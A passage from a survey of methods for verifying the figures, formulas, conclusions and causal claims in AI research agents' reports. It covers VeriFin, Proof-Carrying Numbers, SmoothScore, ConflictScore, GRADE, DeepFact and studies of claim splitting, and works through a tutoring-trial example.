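2. Find the inputs: the program looks for a tagged figure with the right concept, period and unit for each input. It finds $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs.
3. Find authority for the formula: the program accepts an operation stated in the question, a sum that the company declares in its filing, a definition in a curated list of 59 metrics, or a definition in the filing's text.
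4. Compare: a solver computes 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 and checks that the answer lies within half a unit of the last reported digit, here half a million dollars.

The program accepts or rejects the answer, or abstains if it can't establish an input or the formula. The answer under test has no influence on the inputs or the formula, because someone who already knows the answer can usually find a calculation that produces it. For example, "by 8 points on average" is the correct mean of R6 and R7. In *VADE*, a second worker likewise derives each result from the evidence without seeing its value.

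Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. None of the answers it accepted was wrong, as far as their correctness was known. Five of the 18 combinations show what this caution costs:

| Questions | Answers from | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
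| XBRLFiling (600) | Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | GPT-5.5 | 282 | 28 | 0 | 80 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 71 | 0 | 152 |
| FinanceBench (67) | GPT-5.5 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

For comparison, a language model judging the Qwen3-30B answers to XBRLFiling accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones.

Some of the false rejections were errors of scope. In two cases the solver worked correctly but on the wrong calculation, once because VeriFin checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026, and once because it mixed up the net and gross values of a company's property.

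The XBRLFiling results are also the most flattering, because Hall and colleagues built those questions from the sums that companies declare in their filings, which VeriFin also uses as a source of formulas. On FinanceBench it gave no verdict on 20 of the 67 GPT-5.5 answers, even though 19 of its 59 metric definitions were written for that benchmark. Trial reports would be harder still. They have no standard tags, so a language model would have to extract each result, and tables are easy to misread. (The checking instructions in *CompareDR* don't let an unverified table from a PDF establish exact arithmetic by itself.)

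### Proof-Carrying Numbers

VeriFin tests a number after a model has written it, whereas *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, would have the model attach a reference to each number as it writes. The data source supplies a record for every figure, with an identifier, indicator, country, year, value and unit. The model puts the identifier in a tag around the number. The program that displays the text then compares the number with the record and adds a mark only if they match, so the model can't get the mark by writing "verified" in its answer.

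A declared policy determines what counts as a match. The World Bank's figure for Philippine economic growth in 2024 is 5.69201612823412 per cent. In the paper's demonstration, a model wrote 5.69 and the program flagged it because the policy required exact equality. The number would have passed under a policy that allowed rounding to two decimals. Other policies allow "K" for thousands, or a margin of error if the text includes a word like "about".

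Solatorio proves several properties of the scheme, including that a number without a valid record never gets the mark. Early experiments suggest that prompting or light fine-tuning gets models to attach the tags reasonably often, but the paper gives no figures. The proofs cover only whether the number matches the record. If a model wrote that Malaysia's economy grew by 5.69 per cent and attached the Philippine identifier, the comparison would succeed, and a reader would have to inspect the record to notice the error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same kind of error in the agents' papers.

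The scheme doesn't yet cover computed numbers such as ratios and totals. Solatorio suggests that future work could verify them as fixed functions of figures that already have records. The tutoring average would then come with seven identifiers and the instruction "mean".

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for agents that analyse data with code. It records which variables the agent used to compute each result, so a reader can trace a number back to the raw table. A judge could recover 87.6 per cent of the claims in its answers from this record, against 78.5 per cent for the best of the other agents tested. But a traceable answer can still be wrong or useless. A version of the model that had skipped one stage of training reached 95 per cent, while its score on questions about tables fell from 74 to 6 out of 100. The agent can also attach any description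 to a variable, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading one would go unnoticed until somebody inspected it.

### The tutoring average

The claim "by 2 points on average" splits as follows:

| Part | What the checker has to establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The seven reports give +2, −1, −3, +3, −3, +8 and +8. |
| Formula | "On average" means the sum divided by seven, so 14/7 = 2. |
| Scope | The differences are in the same kind of points, and the average covers all seven reports from 2016 to 2023. |

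The inputs need their own check even when the result is right. If the agent had misread R2 as +1, the sum would be 16 and the mean 2.3, which still rounds to 2.

The agent chose a formula for the average but didn't state it in the sentence. If the trial in R2 had ten times as many pupils as each of the others, weighting the same seven inputs by number of pupils would give an average of about 0.3 points instead of 2. A checker can confirm that 2 is the unweighted mean without agreeing that the unweighted mean is the right one to report.

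Scope raises the most doubts here. The trials may have used different tests, and two points out of 20 is a much larger difference than two points out of 100. The average also covers seven reports but only six trials, because R6 and R7 report the same one. Counting that trial once lowers the average to 1.

### Why a trend needs more

"The gap has grown" compares two computed numbers, so each needs its inputs, formula and scope. The agent might have compared the reports from 2016 to 2018 with those from 2020 to 2023. The earlier average is (2 − 1 − 3)/3 = −0.67, so B was slightly ahead. The later average is (3 − 3 + 8 + 8)/4 = 4. On these figures the gap has grown and changed direction.

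The agent's sentence doesn't mention those periods, and other cut-offs give other results:

| Last year of the earlier period | Earlier average | Later average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0.5 | 2.6 | +2.1 |
| 2018 | −0.67 | 4 | +4.67 |
| 2020 | 0.25 | 4.33 | +4.08 |
| 2021 | −0.4 | 8 | +8.4 |
| 2022 | 1 | 8 | +7 |

An agent that looked at the data first could choose 2021 as the cut-off and report a rise of 8.4 points. A checker that recomputed only that comparison would pass it. VeriFin's plan would record the two periods, but the method has no step for trying others. For a handful of reports, a program can instantly compute the comparison at every cut-off and show whether the direction holds. Here A's average rises at five of the six cut-offs and stays level at the other.

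The trend looks fairly robust so far, but it depends on a single trial. The usual test for this kind of dependence leaves out one item at a time and recomputes. With the cut-off after 2018, leaving out any one of the later reports still gives a later average of at least 2.67. But R6 and R7 describe the same trial, so leaving out one keeps that trial's result in the average. Without both, the later average is (3 − 3)/2 = 0. B's small early lead has disappeared and A has not gained a lead, so the gap has shrunk. The test therefore has to leave out one trial at a time, and the checker needs to know which reports describe the same trial.

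Fitting a straight line through all the reports avoids choosing a cut-off, but the slope still depends on the same trial. The line rises by about 1.05 points a year with all seven reports and falls by 0.3 points a year without R6 and R7.

The dates also need checking, because the tutoring table gives the year of each report, and a trial may have tested its pupils years before publication. If the claim compares how well the programmes work now with how well they worked earlier, the checker needs the years of the tests.

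On this evidence, a checker should reject the bare statement that the gap has grown. It could accept a statement that B led by an average of 0.67 points in the three reports from 2016 to 2018, that A led by an average of 4 points in the four from 2020 to 2023, and that A's later lead comes entirely from one trial with two reports.

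## Grade how far the wording exceeds the evidence

"The gap has grown" is too strong, but it has some basis, because A's average rises at five of the six cut-offs. A checker that can only accept or reject has to give it the same verdict as a statement the agent made up. Many conclusions in research reports also have some support, but less than their wording implies. On this view, the remedy is to score each conclusion as a whole by how much stronger or broader it is than the evidence.

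Models often miss overstatement when asked only whether a source supports a claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested four models on 198 pairs of claims. Each pair contained a claim justified by a single passage and a slightly stronger version. For example, one passage gave the number of people infected by each Ebola patient as about 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gave it as exactly 2.0. The models failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as failures. Asking instead whether the evidence justified the strength of the wording cut the failures to 24.5 per cent. The test used only single-source claims, so it doesn't cover conclusions that combine several sources.

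### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett studied those conclusions. They use the word "smoothing" for a conclusion that draws on several pieces of evidence and has support for some of its content, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models for all five steps:

1. Extract the conclusions. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and conditions. The prompt calls it the worst possible error to keep only the assertive half of a hedged statement.
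2. Search the cited documents twice. One search looks for findings that support the conclusion, and the other for findings that a sceptic would hold against it. The sceptical search labels findings that only confirm a limitation the conclusion already admits, so that they don't count against it.
3. List the aspects. A model lists the topics on which each document bears on the conclusion, such as cost or reliability, and merges the lists.
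4. Sort the evidence. Findings on the same aspect go together, whichever side they favour.
5. Score the conclusion. A stronger model reads the sorted evidence and gives a score from 1 to 5.

Each score corresponds to the smallest repair that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as the scope or the certainty |
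| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge has to consider what the wording commits the report to. One sound counterexample disproves "X always works" but not "X can work". One report predicted that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. Searches found 61 items of evidence for the prediction and 77 against. The prediction still scored only 2, because most of the objections were about where the method works badly or costs too much, and a method can be mainstream without working everywhere.

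The prompt includes an instruction not to infer a consensus from the number of items on each side. That is sensible when one paper can supply ten quotations, but "most trials find that A outperforms B" is a claim about a number. If the judge counts the seven reports as seven trials, it will find A ahead in four and might ask only for a caveat. But R6 and R7 describe the same trial, so there are three trials on each side, and the rubric gives a 4 when the evidence is genuinely two-sided. The checker needs an exact count before grading the wording.

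### Seven systems on four benchmarks

Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports on 125 questions from four benchmarks, chosen because a good answer has to draw on many documents. Four of the systems were general models with web search, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol) and two from Anthropic. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The ranges below run from each system's lowest result on a benchmark to its highest:

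| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% |

Scores of 5 were rare, so most of the conclusions had something in them worth keeping. Three patterns recurred:

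- Unsupported composition joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report named three techniques that each make AI models cheaper to run in some settings, and concluded that together they ensure large models stay fast. No source had tried all three at once.
- Scope expansion drops the conditions under which a result held. Some image models of a certain type did well with less computing in particular comparisons, and a report described the whole type as much more efficient.
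- Premature closure presents an open question as settled. One report wrote that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces.

Scope expansion also happens with a single source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten older models with the original texts. For texts that also had human-written summaries, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones.

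It isn't clear why Gemini did so much worse than Luna. Gemini cited 31 to 49 documents per report and Luna cited 9 to 15, and systems that cite more documents tend to smooth more. But within any one system there was almost no such relationship, so the number of documents may not be the cause. Singha Roy and colleagues also saw more smoothing when users asked which of two approaches was more promising and why, a question that pushes an agent to pick a winner and leave out the qualifications.

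### Full documents and better instructions

Agents often cite pages that they have seen only as search snippets, so they may never have come across the qualifications. To test whether this matters, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. In some runs, the agent got the full text of the documents that its first report had cited, with web search turned off. In some, it got instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid building separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't justify. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

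| What the agent had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone. The new reports were 30 to 40 per cent longer and contained slightly fewer main conclusions. In the examples the researchers looked at, the agent often kept its central point and added the missing limits.

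The instructions warn against much the same faults that the judge penalizes, so part of the improvement may come from telling the agent how it will be graded. That can't explain all of the improvement, because the same instructions had much less effect without the documents.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written them. Their scores matched exactly on 58 per cent of the conclusions and were within one point on 96 per cent. The judge, GPT-5, matched the first researcher exactly on 56 per cent and was within one point on 93 per cent, so it agreed with that researcher about as often as the second researcher did.

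However, a one-point difference matters a great deal between 2 and 3, because the percentages in the tables above depend on that boundary. Of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored at 3 or more, the first annotator gave only 62 per cent a score of 3 or more, so the percentages in the tables are much less certain than they look.

The judge may also exaggerate the differences between systems. On the 73 conclusions, the first annotator gave Luna an average of 1.96 and Gemini 2.71, while GPT-5 gave them 1.71 and 3.04. GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher towards Gemini and DR Tulu. The sample is too small to show favouritism, but an evaluator could easily check for it by using judges from several companies. One such judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave Gemini's conclusions an average of 4.42 and matched the annotator exactly only 19 per cent of the time.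 All the judges ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

The evidence that SmoothScore collects seems useful whatever the score. When Luna and Sonnet 5 used it to revise their reports, their marks on a separate expert-written rubric rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, respectively. When they used the full documents, which were five to ten times as long, their marks rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points.

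### Counting the sources for and against

Before asking a model to judge the strength of a conclusion, a checker can measure how many sources agree with it. An early method for product reviews did this. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, argued that one supporting review is not enough for a statement in a summary, because a summary should contain opinions that many buyers share. For a product with $m$ reviews and a summary with $n$ statements, let $s_k$ be the number of reviews that imply statement $k$. The score is

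$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{1}{n} \left( w_1 \frac{s_1}{m} + w_2 \frac{s_2}{m} + \dots + w_n \frac{s_n}{m} \right).$$

The weight $w_k$ is 0 if the statement is trivial, meaning it follows just from someone having bought the product ("It is a shoe"), or if an earlier statement in the summary already implies it. Otherwise the weight is 1.

Malon scored summaries of product reviews, with eight reviews per product. Summaries written by people scored 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.18 to 0.19 for sentences picked at random from the reviews. A program that chose sentences to maximize the score reached 0.47. People evidently find it hard to keep track of how common each opinion is, even with only eight reviews.

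In the tutoring example, "A outperforms B" has a prevalence of 4/7. But "most trials find that A outperforms B" scores 0 because no single report implies it, so a checker has to remove "most" before using the formula. A report that contradicts the statement also counts the same as an unrelated one, since neither adds to $s_k$.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, separate those two cases. They split a text into small claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first of their two measures is the share of claims with conflicting evidence. The second is the average, over all claims, of

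$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}.$$

Lower is better on both measures. Four reports support "A outperforms B" and three contradict it, so the claim counts as conflicting and has a ratio of 3/7, or 0.43. Readers need both measures, because a claim that every document contradicts has no conflict by the first measure but the worst possible ratio by the second.

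Finding the conflicts is fairly easy for current models. In 93 per cent of 2,293 test cases, the method correctly decided whether the documents conflicted. Getting models to write about conflicts proved harder. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report. About half of the claims in the reports had conflicting evidence, and instructions to hedge barely changed that share. With the most detailed instructions, it fell from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

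Splitting may be part of the cause. If an agent writes "R1 finds A ahead, but R2 finds B ahead", a splitter may turn this into two claims that each give only one of the results, so a balanced sentence looks like two overconfident ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened with their more detailed instructions. SmoothScore keeps such a sentence whole, which may be one reason why similar instructions had a much larger effect in the experiment with full documents. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

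Settling the balance of opinion before any writing begins may be safer. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) converts each film review into positive or negative opinions on aspects such as plot and pacing. A program then works out the overall position that disagrees least with the individual reviews, and a language model only puts that position into words. Some strong models handled disagreement well without this help, but weaker ones did much better with it.

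### What "X causes Y" has to establish

Counting sources for and against a causal summary helps little, because the sources may all be accurate and still not show the cause. A claim that X causes Y has four parts to check: whether X and Y are correlated, whether X leads to Y or the reverse, whether the studies have ruled out other explanations, and whether they cover the people or cases in the claim.

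Suppose the agent explains A's lead by writing, "Better tutor training raises pupils' scores, which is why A outperforms B." It cites three sources:

- A staff survey reports that A's tutors have had 40 hours of training on average and B's tutors 15.
- A study of other schools reports that pupils score higher when their tutors have had more training.
- R6 reports that A's pupils scored 8 points higher than B's.

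Each source is accurate, and the agent has read each one correctly. The explanation still goes well beyond them:

| Part of the claim | What the sources establish |
|---|---|
| Association: more training goes with higher scores. | The school study reports this. |
| Direction: training raises scores, and not the reverse. | Nothing. Schools may send their most successful tutors on more courses. |
| Alternatives: nothing else explains the link. | Very little. Richer schools may pay for both more training and smaller groups. |
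| Population: the evidence covers the pupils in A and B. | Only R6 does, and it didn't test training. |

If R6 assigned pupils to the programmes at random, A is unlikely to have simply had abler pupils. But R6 compared whole programmes, which may also differ in group size or teaching materials, so it can't show that training made the difference. Concluding that it did is unsupported composition, and a checker that verifies each finding separately will miss it.

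Adding "may" would not be enough. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that a causal claim may need to be restated as an association or limited to a narrower setting. It would be fair to write that A's tutors have had more training and that a study of other schools links training to scores, but that none of the cited studies tested whether training explains A's lead. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a careful answer would also name the specific obstacles, such as the possible effect of group size, and propose a study to settle the question. For example, a study could give a randomly chosen half of B's tutors the training that A's tutors get.

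A checker can grade causal overstatement by comparing the claim with the method behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) does this for research on the inner workings of AI models, using a ladder with three rungs, from lowest to highest: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened if things had been different. The score is the number of rungs by which the claim exceeds the method. Of 185 claims, 53.5 per cent allowed a reading at least one rung too high, and 12.4 per cent allowed a reading two rungs too high. The paper attributes this to loose terminology and doesn't conclude that the underlying results are wrong. The school study is on the lowest rung, but "which is why A outperforms B" is on the highest, because it implies that A would not have been ahead without the extra training.

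Comparing a claim with the source's own wording is less reliable, because authors overstate too. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. An agent that has read only the abstract can therefore copy its wording accurately and still overstate the evidence.

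### GRADE

Medicine has a standard system, GRADE, for grading a body of evidence by the quality of its studies. More than 100 organizations use it, including the World Health Organization. It rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies normally starts at low, because the groups they compare may have differed from the beginning.

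Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- The studies have serious flaws in their design or conduct.
- Their results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
- They cover different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- They are too small to give a precise estimate.
- Studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished.

Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for each problem, or by two if the problem is very serious. They can also raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

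The rating then determines the wording. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, developed standard phrases through workshops and a survey of people who write and use reviews:

| Certainty | Wording for a large benefit |
|---|---|
| High | X results in a large improvement |
| Moderate | X likely results in a large improvement |
| Low | X may result in a large improvement |
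| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain |

One example is a review in which waiving fees for cataract surgery nearly doubled the number of people who had it. The certainty was low, partly because the true effect could have been anything from a 14 per cent increase to more than a threefold one. A summary that simply reported an increase would lead readers to think the matter settled.

If the tutoring trials were randomized, a reviewer would start by rating the certainty of their evidence as high. The differences range from 3 points in B's favour to 8 in A's, which lowers the rating one level, to moderate, unless something explains the spread. If the margin of error around the average also includes a worthwhile lead for either programme, the rating falls to low, and the agent should write that A may improve scores slightly more than B. The explanation about training rests on an observational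 study, so its rating starts at low and drops to very low because the study covers other schools.

A checker could grade a causal summary by counting how many levels its wording goes beyond the evidence. For example, "A results in higher scores" would be two levels too strong. The advantage over a single score from a judge is that a reader can dispute the stated reason for each lost level.

The rating still takes judgement, and Schünemann and colleagues recommend that two people rate independently and then resolve their differences. Rating also requires information that an agent's notes may not contain, such as how the trials assigned pupils and how many dropped out. GRADE's starting levels are for claims about the effects of an intervention, so they suit "A improves scores" much better than "the gap has grown".

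## Do fact splitters built on biographies work on research reports?

Researchers developed most fact splitters on biographies or chatbot answers. When a checker that uses one gives a wrong verdict on a research report, the splitter may have changed the meaning of the sentence, or it may have kept the meaning and the rest of the checker misjudged the claims.

The sentence "Most of the seven reports find A ahead" is true of the tutoring table. One splitter might reduce it to "R1 finds A ahead", which the verifier would accept. Another might leave the sentence intact, and the verifier would wrongly reject it because no single report supports it. Judging the splitters only by these verdicts would favor the first, even though it dropped the claim about most of the reports.

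Most studies look only at the verdicts, perhaps because measuring meaning takes people who will compare each sentence with the claims taken from it.

### DeepFact

The main evidence that older checkers do badly on research reports comes from *DeepFact*, a benchmark of 944 sentences from 20 reports. The researchers labelled whole sentences partly to keep splitters' mistakes out of the answer key and partly so that future checkers of any design could use the benchmark.

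The researchers first had to test whether people could label such sentences. They recruited PhD students who had published in the field they would be checking. Each student wrote six research questions, received six reports from three research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers then picked 40 claims per report, favouring important claims and those that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

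A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. The test set contains 143 of them, and 120 are false because the researchers altered a real sentence to introduce an error. For example, one report listed persistence among the factors associated with better listening scores in language learners. In the altered version, persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence.

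Working alone, the experts judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly. Someone who marked every claim unsupported would have scored 84 per cent. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes came from accepting false claims as true.

In each of the three auditing rounds that followed, the experts saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons, and changed their label only if the agent had the better evidence. The agents improved each round, but the experts didn't know this. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4 per cent, then 85.3, then 90.9. In the first audit, the agent helped them correct themselves on 22.4 per cent of the hidden claims and misled them on only 2.8 per cent.

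However, the hidden claims are a poor test of how well experts judge broad synthesis. The researchers chose true claims that were narrow enough to confirm easily, such as a specific statistic with a citation, while the false claims include overgeneralizations. The test therefore shows whether experts can catch an overstated synthesis, but not whether they can confirm a sound one, since rejecting every broad claim would not lower their score.

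The researchers then used the audited labels to compare checkers, including their own, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, summarizes them, and asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries left out. All the checkers below used GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
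| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| VERISCORE | 52.5% | 37.0% |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points. The last four checkers in the table all judge small claims. About 60 per cent of the test sentences are supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have beaten all four.

Splitting may not be the reason. The four older checkers judge claims from search snippets, while DeepFact-Eval draws on full documents and costs $1.16 per sentence. GPT-Researcher, a deep research agent that the researchers adapted for checking, judges whole sentences as DeepFact-Eval does, yet it scored 14 points lower. The quality of the search and reading evidently matters a great deal.

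The scoring also put the older checkers at a disadvantage. To compare them with DeepFact-Eval, the researchers combined the older checkers' verdicts on small claims into one verdict per sentence, failing a sentence if any of its claims failed. If a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in five and its errors are independent, it will accept only 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent of true sentences that contain four claims, which is about what SAFE managed. The same errors would lower the percentage score that these checkers usually report by 20 points.

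DeepFact-Eval also splits some sentences. In one published example, it divides a sentence about scoring methods into two parts and finds evidence on each. In another, it accepts a whole sentence that contains one error. The sentence lists Natural Questions among sets of "multi-hop" questions, which need several pieces of evidence, although its questions usually need only one. The rest of the sentence is correct, so a splitter that isolated the claim about Natural Questions might have exposed the error.

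The labels may favour DeepFact-Eval too, because two of the three agents that the experts audited were versions of it. The comparison is good evidence that the older checkers, taken as a whole, are unfit for research reports, but it doesn't show how much of their failure is due to their splitters.

### Four tests of splitting

Other studies have tested splitting more directly, with mixed results.

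*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small, cheap verifiers, compared checking whole claims with checking their parts. A model split each claim, typically into two to four facts. The verifier checked each fact against the same document, and the claim passed only if all its facts did. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 75.3 to 75.6 per cent. Among seven smaller verifiers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, so the paper recommends against it at this stage unless a clear benefit appears, though it says splitting may still be necessary for finding the evidence.

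That test assumed that one document is enough to support each claim, and none of its datasets included claims that needed evidence from several documents. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a splitter breaks up a claim about seven trials.

V, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *QUANTEMP*, split claims to search for evidence. They collected 15,514 claims with numbers or dates that professional fact-checkers had already examined. A language model turned each claim into yes-or-no questions, and a program retrieved the best snippet for each of three questions. A classifier then judged the whole claim using the questions and snippets. For comparison, the program retrieved three snippets by searching for the claim itself.

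The questions raised macro-F1 from 52.5 to 57.1 out of 100. The gain was largest on comparisons, where the score rose from 40.7 to 53.6. One such claim was that a vaccine safety body had recorded 20 times more adverse reactions than a government agency. Checking it requires a figure from each organization, and a search for the whole sentence may find only one of the two.

The choice of splitter also mattered. A second method, which turns a claim into a short program of checks, raised the overall score by only one point and lowered it on claims about dates and ranges. Yet two annotators who examined 20 claims rated this method's coverage at 4.6 out of 5, against 4.5 for the method that raised the score more. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a splitter can cover a claim fully without doing much to help a checker reach the right verdict.

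The classifier's scores may also depend less on evidence than they seem to. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) reports that a similar classifier, trained on the same claims with no evidence, reached a macro-F1 of 50.7. That is less than two points below the version given search results for the whole claim. The classifier must have learned which kinds of wording tend to appear in false claims. Some of the gain from splitting could therefore have come from the questions in the classifier's input rather than from better snippets. The 2025 paper also notes that the original evidence included pages published after the claims, which a fact-checker working at the time could not have seen.

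On the same claims, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, found that splitting gave slightly worse results. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reason about each claim ten times, and a trained verifier picked the best attempt. Adding sub-questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. When a majority vote decided instead, adding them barely changed the score, from 46.2 to 46.4.

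Chungkham and colleagues think some sub-questions led the model to side issues, and that ten attempts already covered the different aspects of a claim. Even without sub-questions, the model easily drifted to side issues. In one case, it labelled the evidence as conflicting when one source gave Kenya's remittance income in shillings and another gave the equivalent amount in dollars.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports a gain of 0.06 from splitting rumours. The gain depended on matching evidence to each part of a claim, but the model also received the correct verdict on every part from human annotators. With matched evidence alone, splitting slightly lowered macro-F1, from 0.564 to 0.549, but raised balanced accuracy from 0.607 to 0.622. Real checkers have to predict the verdicts on the parts. When the same model did that on a smaller test set, it scored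 0.60 with matched evidence and 0.43 when it received all the evidence for every part. Matched evidence therefore seems to limit the damage from wrong verdicts, but these results don't show that it makes splitting worthwhile by itself.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because splitting had a different job in each study. The table gives changes in balanced accuracy for *MiniCheck* and in macro-F1 for the others, all on a scale of 100:

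| Study | What splitting changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck* | The verifier judged each part separately against the same document. | −3.3 to +1.2 |
| V and colleagues | The program searched for each part, and a classifier judged the whole claim. | +1.0 or +4.6, depending on the splitter |
| Chungkham and colleagues | The model had sub-questions to consider as it reasoned. | −1.5 or +0.2, depending on who chose the answer |
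| *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* | The model received separate evidence for each part. | +6.3 with correct verdicts on the parts, −1.6 without |

Splitting seems to help most when searching for evidence, especially when a comparison needs a figure for each side. It helps little when the verifier already has the evidence. For the tutoring sentence, this suggests searching for each trial's result separately, then judging "most" against all the results together. This is still a guess, because none of the four studies used research reports.

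### A benchmark that rarely needs synthesis

The *MiniCheck* result also depends on what its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, tests. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reason step by step through about 30,400 examples from the benchmark. They kept the 24,100 in which the model's verdict matched the official label and sorted the reasoning into six types.

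The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly matched or contradicted the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer, except in one dataset of news summaries, where about half the cases required it. Checking a procedure or sequence step by step made up less than 1 per cent of cases in every dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch also found almost no numerical reasoning. They show why that matters with a document that gives water's boiling point as 212F. A specialised verifier with seven billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100C, apparently because "100" wasn't in the document.

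The benchmark may contain somewhat more synthesis than they found, because they discarded the 21 per cent of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and those probably included a disproportionate share of hard cases. They also relied on a single model's account of its reasoning. But "synthesis" here usually means combining sentences from one document, such as several customers' complaints about a restaurant's food, which is easier than combining seven trial reports.

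If a claim closely matches a passage, its parts usually match the same passage, so a verifier should reach much the same verdict whether it checks the claim whole or in parts. The small average effect of splitting in *MiniCheck* is roughly what one would expect from such claims, but it can't be generalized to counts, averages or trends.

### Splitting the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

One study, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), adapted splitting to research prose and measured whether the split preserved the meaning. The researchers built a benchmark from Cochrane's systematic reviews, each of which combines the studies on one medical question. They turned each review's stated objective into a question and used its authors' conclusions as the answer, which had given them 9,214 pairs by October 2026. An AI agent researches the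 question and writes its own conclusion, and a program compares that conclusion with the review's.

To make the comparison, the program splits both conclusions into facts:

1. It divides the text into sentences.
2. GPT-5.1 splits each sentence into single facts.
3. GPT-5.1 rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own.
4. A smaller model finds facts that are still incomplete and adds the missing reference, comparison or condition.
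5. The smaller model removes facts that neither help to answer the question nor give necessary context.
6. It removes facts that repeat another fact from the same sentence.

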